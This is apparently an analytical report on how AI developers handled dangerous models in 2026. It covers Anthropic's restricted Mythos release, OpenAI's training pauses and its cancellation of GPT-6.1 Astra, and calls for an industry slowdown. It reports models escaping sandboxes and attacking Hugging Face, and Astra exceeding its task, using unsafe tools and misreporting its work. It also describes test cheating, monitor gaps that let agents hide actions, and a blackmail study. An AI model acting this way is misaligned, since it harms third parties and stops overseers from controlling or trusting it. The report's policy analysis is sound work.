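Financial institutions reacted quickly. The BBC, quoted in Lusthaus (2026), reported "serious concerns" among finance ministers, central bankers and financiers that Mythos could undermine the security of financial systems. Fortune (2026) described similar worries in April about the scale and speed of attacks that AI could make possible. AISI's test gives only limited support for these fears because the simulated network lacked the active defenders that a large bank would normally have. JPMorganChase was better placed than most banks because it could use the model on its own systems.

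Software maintainers had the most direct evidence of how well Mythos found flaws, and their reports, which Epoch AI collected, were mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare valued Mythos's ability to combine minor flaws into serious attacks, which helped the company decide what to fix first.

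The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos reported five problems in their code, but only one was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. The other four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than earlier tools had. Developers had already checked curl heavily, reportedly with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. The security start-up AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already pointed to the right piece of code, but the claim still casts some doubt on how much of the discovery work needed Mythos.

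Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Epoch AI warns that the organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. It concludes that Mythos was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is uncertain and may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Those improvements would still help maintainers, who have to check every report.

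### Governments

Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with US officials before the announcement. In *Project Glasswing*, it wrote that these abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A foreign government could read the page as both a warning about a dangerous technology and a call to get further ahead with it. The call for a lead may have undone some of the good done by withholding the model from general release.

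The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #165*, thought Mythos was part of the reason Anthropic and the White House were starting to get along again. But the government also wanted control over who could use the model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, federal restrictions on Mythos included export controls. The think tank objects that limiting access concentrates power in a few companies, while policies that would help society withstand cyberattacks are underfunded. An article in Lawfare says security agencies might seek a "Mythos-like ban" on open-source models, which are almost impossible to control after release.

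Export controls restrict who may use a model without slowing the training of the next one, and other countries may conclude from them that they need their own.

### Fear-based marketing

Critics had accused Anthropic of exploiting fear before Mythos. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means shaping rules to protect the company from smaller competitors.

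Sacks returned to the subject on *All-In* three days after the Mythos announcement. He said Anthropic had shown it was good at releasing products and at scaring people, and had "a proven pattern of using fear as a way to market". His favourite example was a study in which an earlier Claude model blackmailed a user. He said researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result, and that nobody had seen such blackmail in real use in the year since, although open models had become just as capable.

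On Mythos itself, however, Sacks gave Anthropic credit and called the danger "more on the real side". He reasoned that models that are better at coding will also be better at finding bugs, so it made sense to give software companies a head start. He thought Chinese open models were about six months behind and urged companies to use that time to fix their code. Citing him only as a critic of the Mythos announcement leaves out his support for the restricted release.

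His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya was more dismissive, calling the announcement "mostly theater" and comparing it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Gerstner, who has invested in Anthropic, thought the company deserved a lot of credit. In a podcast interview that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and implied that it suited people who wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. He had a commercial reason to say so, but his reaction suggests that at least one rival did not see the announcement as a reason to slow down.

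Other critics objected to how people were meant to receive the claims. Malik (2026) started from the name Mythos and argued that a community accepts a myth without verifying it. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April warnings. He added that two months later the company had put in some guardrails and decided the model was no longer too dangerous to sell.

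Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class with better safeguards, so the June release did not contradict the announcement. Marcus still has a point about the timing, because Anthropic had not said how good the safeguards needed to be. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it released the models because the safeguards had passed a test or because it was ready to sell them.

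The replies to these critics mostly concern whether the danger was real. On the day of the announcement, the developer Willison (2026) defended the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* argued that Mythos automates work done by some of the most prized teams in American intelligence, so nobody could credibly deny that language models matter for national security. AISI and Epoch AI provide better evidence, because they measured the capability and compared it with other models'.

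Amodei has answered the charge of self-interest more directly. In August he said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). In October he claimed that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by holding the model back from February to June.

### What would settle the dispute

AISI's test results make it hard to sustain the charge that Mythos's skill at exploits was exaggerated. A finding that Mythos was no better than Opus 4.6 would have proved that charge. But the results are compatible with both caution and a marketing plan, because a company can market a product by describing a real danger, and here the dangerous skill was also a selling point.

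What Anthropic gave up is better evidence of its motives, but the $100 million in credits is a weak signal. StationLM puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time at $30 billion, so the credits were worth a little more than one day's revenue. They probably cost Anthropic less than that, since it valued them at its own prices, and they introduced the model to some of the largest potential customers in the world.

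Four months of lost sales would be a much stronger signal, but Amodei's figure needs support. About 15 weeks passed between the start of internal use and the June release, but Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing and improving the model anyway. The version it gave to partners in April was considerably stronger than an early one. Epoch AI's estimates put Mythos about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, which makes a lead of several months plausible. However, the estimates have wide margins of error and cover only one field. Anthropic's researchers had the model throughout, so the delay reduced the company's research lead little, if at all.

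The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* mentions a less flattering theory about the wait, that Mythos was too large and expensive to offer widely in the spring. If Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve the public before June, it lost very little by waiting, and even a careless company would have waited.

Anthropic's internal forecasts from February and March would help show how many customers it expected to be able to serve, what release date it had planned before it saw the security results, and how much revenue it thought a delay would cost. The case that it acted out of caution would be strong if it had the chips and a spring launch date, and postponed the launch over the objections of its sales staff. But if the plan had always been a small launch in April and a large one in June, the critics would have the better explanation.

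Outsiders can check the warning's accuracy without such access. They could give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unexamined code, then compare what each finds. They could also go through the hashes. The promised documents for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 7 April were due by 20 August, and specialists can count how many appeared on time and how many described a serious vulnerability.

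## OpenAI in summer and autumn 2026: a critical rating, two pauses and a cancelled release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but kept using it internally. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI halted training and internal use as well as a release. It paused training twice, each time after its models broke out of isolated test environments. Between the two pauses it gave a model called Astra its highest risk rating, and in late September it cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The public often learned of these steps well after OpenAI took them.

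| Step | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it first | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training pause | Two weeks from late July | 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | None announced, since the pause was over |
| Possible Critical rating for Astra | 6 August | 7 August | OpenAI, through Axios | Internal Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Meeting those rules |
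| Hold on the largest training run | Until 28 August | Hold on 18 August, restart on 1 September | OpenAI | That run | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Critical rating for Astra | By 1 September | 1 September | OpenAI | Nothing new, but few people got the advanced hacking abilities | Wider access for defenders to follow |
| Second training pause | 20 September to 1 October | Start on 25 September, end on 23 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models with tools | A repaired security gap and further attack tests |
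| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | By 28 September | 28 September | The Wall Street Journal | A release planned for October | None reported |

### The first pause

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported. The company took responsibility on 21 July.

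OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of that work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

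OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Some readers thought it was still in effect, and a forum post was titled *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI disclosed in the same announcement that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

One advantage of announcing a pause after it ends is that the company has already accepted the delay, so rivals do not have to trust it to finish the pause. But nobody outside OpenAI could see this pause while it lasted, so rivals still have to take the company's word that it happened, and they have lost the chance to match it.

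The hold on the largest run had no end date, and rivals could have responded to it. OpenAI planned to run smaller training experiments first, to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that models behave as intended and accept human oversight. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later and disclosed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

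OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had come at "great cost" and had delayed frontier research. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the lost training time, which a competitor would most want to know about. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. That expense continues for as long as the monitoring does, so it may be better evidence of a change in priorities than a two-week pause.

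### An incident or a precaution

In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. But the evidence about Astra cannot have prompted the two-week pause, which began in late July, because OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August. In September, OpenAI described the pause as a response to the breach.

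OpenAI had stopped training because its models had attacked another company, but press coverage could easily have led readers to conclude that it stopped because it foresaw a danger. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the new safety practices as a response to the finding about Astra, and quoted Altman, who wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

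A pause after a breach like this one is weak evidence of caution, because even a careless company would have good reason to find the fault before a second attack brought lawsuits and regulation. A precautionary pause is stronger evidence, because a careless company could have carried on without anybody noticing.

OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August as a precaution, based on test results. Astra had not taken part in the breach. OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August.

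### Rating Astra "Critical"

OpenAI told Axios first that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Axios ran the story under the headline *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), although OpenAI had written only about internal work and safeguards and had not mentioned a delay. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It did not publish the original launch date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the delay was.

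The first announcement came four weeks before the rollout began on 3 September, so outsiders could judge how capable OpenAI's models were sooner than if they had waited for the release. But it also gave competitors early notice of a strong model.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

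OpenAI's evidence for the rating was more direct than the quizzes and stand-in tasks behind the 2025 announcements. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI had rated High, and used far less text. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

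These results let OpenAI replace "cannot rule out" with a definite finding in less than four weeks. Competitors also learned a good deal from them about OpenAI's position, including that Astra was much more efficient than its predecessor.

In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model rated Critical, the policy's most serious rating, until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In August it took the narrower step of setting stricter rules and letting any Astra work that met them continue. The company may have considered these rules adequate safeguards, in which case it kept its promise, but neither the August announcement nor *Path to Astra* mentions the promise to halt. By the time OpenAI published the rating, it had already restarted the large run for future versions of Astra, and the rating did not stop any work that was still running.

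The rating limited what customers could do with Astra. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Other defenders would get them later through Daybreak. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

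OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the breach. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

AISI later found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both this result and the earlier, more reassuring one can be correct, because the two sets of tests measured different things. Together they show that a model can pass tests modelled on the last incident and still misbehave in other ways.

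### The second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be training without internet access, reached the internet through a gap in the network restrictions. It sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, including "What is the capital of France", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

The queries were harmless, but the response exposed a weakness in the safeguards that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Those safeguards were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the alert came after 15 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three more. But the training run should have stopped automatically and didn't, and nobody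 stopped it by hand for more than two hours.

OpenAI published its report on Friday 25 September and announced that it had paused further work. Accounts differed on what had stopped. Mint listed training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, posted that "all inference" for those models had stopped, which would cover use without tools as well. Many headlines mentioned only training. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped.

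Reports also differed on the cause of the pause. On the same Friday, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), linked the pause to those incidents and reported that the decision to halt came hours after their disclosure. According to Kahn and Hindustan Times, OpenAI's own report tied the pause to the escape on 20 September. By publishing both on the same day, OpenAI made it easy to attribute the pause to the wrong incident.

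The second pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it would have started on 20 September, the day of the escape. If so, OpenAI had suspended work five days before it announced the pause, and the AP story wrongly gave the announcement date as the date of the decision.

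The public therefore knew about the pause for only its last six days, and then had no way of knowing for 22 days that it had ended. A competitor that stopped training on 25 September and waited for OpenAI to restart would have lost about three weeks to a company that was already training again. Deployment lag creates the same risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI could have avoided this risk by announcing the restart in one sentence on 1 October, without revealing anything about its methods.

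The restart condition was more specific than in August. OpenAI promised to resume only once it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", meaning attacks by its own testers. It told the Associated Press that it would wait until it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety non-profit Nightingale, told Hindustan Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch.

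OpenAI's October account suggests that it did more than patch one gap. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services and flaws that nobody had known about. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. It wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more determined agent could get there undetected.

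In its public account, OpenAI does not mention anyone outside the company confirming that it had met its conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

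### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Astra was a different model from the one that had escaped eight days earlier. OpenAI had intended to put Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, to handle complex tasks with less human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Jain said OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up when work became difficult, but that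 a more persistent model may also be more likely to push past its limits.

Capability thresholds would not have caught this problem, because they measure what a model is able to do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. A company could follow a threshold policy exactly and still release a model that ignores its instructions, unless it also sets a standard for behaviour. OpenAI apparently had such a standard, since Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders don't know what it was or how far short the model fell.

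The cancellation is better evidence of caution than either training pause. OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had reached customers, and it gave up a launch that was only weeks away. The news also broke the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a flagship product. But the company also had a commercial reason to cancel. An agent that misreports its work is not only more dangerous but also a worse product, because customers who hand over long tasks need to know what it has done.

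OpenAI also had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that month. It released GPT-6.1 Sol just after the cancellation. OpenAI held back one model that had failed its tests but kept releasing others.

Gangwar's headline, which mentioned lying and cheating, was much harsher than Jain's own description. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". A company that cancels a release and explains why has to expect coverage like Gangwar's, while a competitor that quietly drops a model may get none.

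### What rivals did

Axios presented the August announcements as a contest with Anthropic in which OpenAI had "blinked first". On 14 August, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI's training pause became public four days later, so the report was not a reply to it. But Anthropic already knew that OpenAI had restricted work on Astra, and it did not treat this as a reason to promise to do the same.

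Anthropic's models had also misbehaved. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) reported that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The timing is consistent with a response to OpenAI, but Anthropic's own incidents explain the decisions equally well.

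Meta also delayed a model, although the trade publication PYMNTS had contrasted the two companies in its headline on OpenAI's August announcement, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He did not attribute the delay to OpenAI's restraint.

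None of this shows that a competitor changed its schedule because OpenAI had paused. Axios wrote that the two leading developers might instead end up on different release timelines, while both were preparing to go public. Establishing an effect would require knowing what Anthropic and Meta had planned before August.

The breach seems to have influenced other developers more than the pauses did. A source told Axios that the breach had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about building larger models safely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it among his reasons when he called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. The pauses showed only how one company had reacted, but the breach may have made the danger seem more real, because competitors with similar models could see that they might be next.

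After news of the second pause, US President Donald Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". He claimed, without naming anyone, that others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was leading China by a lot.

In August the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but noted that the details and the follow-through mattered, according to the technology site tbreak. In September OpenAI said the first pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable safety risk. That commitment did not depend on what its rivals did. Altman had written on X in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

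## From pausing alone to pausing together: the calls for a joint slowdown

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone. Over the summer, people across the industry began to argue for slowing down together, and by mid-September the heads of four frontier developers had publicly agreed. Only two of the four companies made specific promises, and neither promised to slow down.

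### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document behind its ASL-3 safeguards, in September 2023. The policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

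Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

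The old pledge already had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Few people seem to have noticed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his post argued about whether earlier descriptions of if-then commitments had ever included an exception for when rivals carried on.

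Anthropic made the change mainly because of the collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In its announcement, Anthropic described lessons from two and a half years of using the policy. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. Even a long laboratory trial that it supported did not settle how dangerous its models were in biology, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. US federal policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, since RAND had judged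 its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to pause or take very expensive measures, so the company had an incentive to avoid declaring this.

The critics' best argument, made by Williams and Freund, is that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have pushed others to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while justifying the model's release would not have the same effect. They also worry that the eleven other companies that had adopted similar policies might now follow Anthropic in weakening them. On balance, they still preferred an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

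The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing safety promises from any lab. Karnofsky, who was giving only his own views, had expected some people to be upset. The prospect of losing trust is supposed to make a published promise believable, but whatever penalty Anthropic foresaw was not enough to make it keep the pledge.

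### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy contains conditional commitments, which are promises to slow or stop only if stated conditions hold. The two that include a delay concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

If Anthropic has such a model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer has a significant lead. If it instead has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

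Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the greatest risks when the race is close. Anthropic also does not promise to delay if it cannot tell what its competitors are doing, and it admits that it will often lack this information. The appendix therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is unsure about a rival, even though it strengthened its safeguards when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4 at that model's release.

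In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. The 8 July version still included the appendix.

In June Anthropic put the idea more simply, saying it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. This covers more cases than the appendix, because rivals would only have to slow down, not show that their models were safe, but "would expect to" is a weaker commitment than "will".

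That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the release of models that fail external tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. He compared this to US aircraft regulation. He was not yet calling for a slowdown himself. He thought tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to get ahead of the evidence.

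### The July letter

In July, employees of the leading AI companies and others signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, explains that the signatories wanted companies and governments to develop the ability to slow AI progress later if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

People with very different expectations about AI supported this modest request. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, but stressed that the number was little more than a feeling. The policy writer Dean Ball expects things to go very well with "even moderate prudence". He had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still faster than today's.

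The economist Samuel Hammond argued that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, felt unprepared for it, and were stuck in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. He proposed an agreement modelled on section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, with narrow exemptions from antitrust rules. Under it, the companies could share safety practices, pay for outside evaluations and follow an agreed procedure for delays.

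After the Hugging Face attack, some people wanted more than preparation. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause and quoting their own policies. Meta had written in 2025 that it would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, and OpenAI had promised to halt development at its Critical threshold. Sanders also quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which the company had withdrawn six months earlier.

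### We Must Pace the Frontier

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". Six days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, linked to it as evidence that companies across the industry were starting to use AI to build the next generation of AI. He gave this as one of two reasons for changing his mind, the other being the Hugging Face attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group of misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

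He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he believed that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

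His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its models and its training processes.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
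3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

### Who agreed, and to what

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of three other AI companies responded to Amodei's essay the same day. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

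Berkowitz says the four labs endorsed a slower pace of development, but this overstates Musk's support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could keep training stronger models and using them internally. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that neither Musk nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan.

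Mark Zuckerberg did not join them, and a few days later he implied that the industry did not need to slow down. President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

| Company | Response to the essay | What it bound itself to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei wrote it | Admit embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need to pace | Admit embedded evaluators |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote that Amodei was right | Nothing |
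| Google DeepMind | Hassabis called the direction correct | Nothing |
| Meta | Zuckerberg implied that no industry slowdown was needed | Nothing |

None of the five accepted a limit on how fast it would improve its models. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could cost the company money, but it does not restrict training either.

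Anthropic has begun to carry out its commitment. Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work at the company (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Many critics thought the leading companies were trying to protect their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race for market share was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but did not see why the winning company should set the pace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

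Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes how Anthropic could gain an advantage by accepting an expensive rule and then asking the state to impose it on everyone else, if the rule burdens competitors more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only large, established companies could afford to comply, so new ones would fail.

Amodei's proposals partly address the point about new companies. The testing he proposed in June would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and in September he called for regulating "all US frontier AI companies", not every developer. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. A start-up would therefore avoid most of the burden until it neared the frontier, but would then face the same rules as companies with far more money.

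How much a joint slowdown protects the leading company depends on which companies have to slow down. If all of them slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead for longer. If only the most advanced companies have to slow down, the others catch up, which a cartel would try to prevent. But the leaders are more likely to agree to an equal slowdown because each loses fewer customers if its competitors slow down too, and that protection from competition is also what makes the agreement look like a cartel.

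The danger could be real even if the motive were selfish. Il Foglio criticizes the evidence more directly, saying that Amodei does not explain how he got from one incident, in a test with safeguards switched off, to a forecast about the whole internet within a year. If competitors are supposed to give up revenue because of that forecast, they need to see his reasoning.

### China and the size of the lead

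Some opponents accepted that AI was dangerous but thought a slowdown would give China the lead. David Sacks, the former White House official, spent the day the essay was published making this case, according to Berkowitz.

Amodei had anticipated this. He wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. In April Sacks had put Chinese open models about six months behind. If that was still true in September, companies in democracies could slow down by about six months, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. They might have longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, since a slowdown in America would then delay Chinese models too.

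He therefore also wanted to widen the lead, with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft and copying of models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that this works against the third step of his plan. It draws on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the trailing side may race ahead while the leader pauses. In that model, the danger ends when the trailing side comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

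The first Chinese reactions gave him little encouragement. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A government that sees the call this way is unlikely to treat it as evidence that AI is dangerous.

### A promise that never falls due

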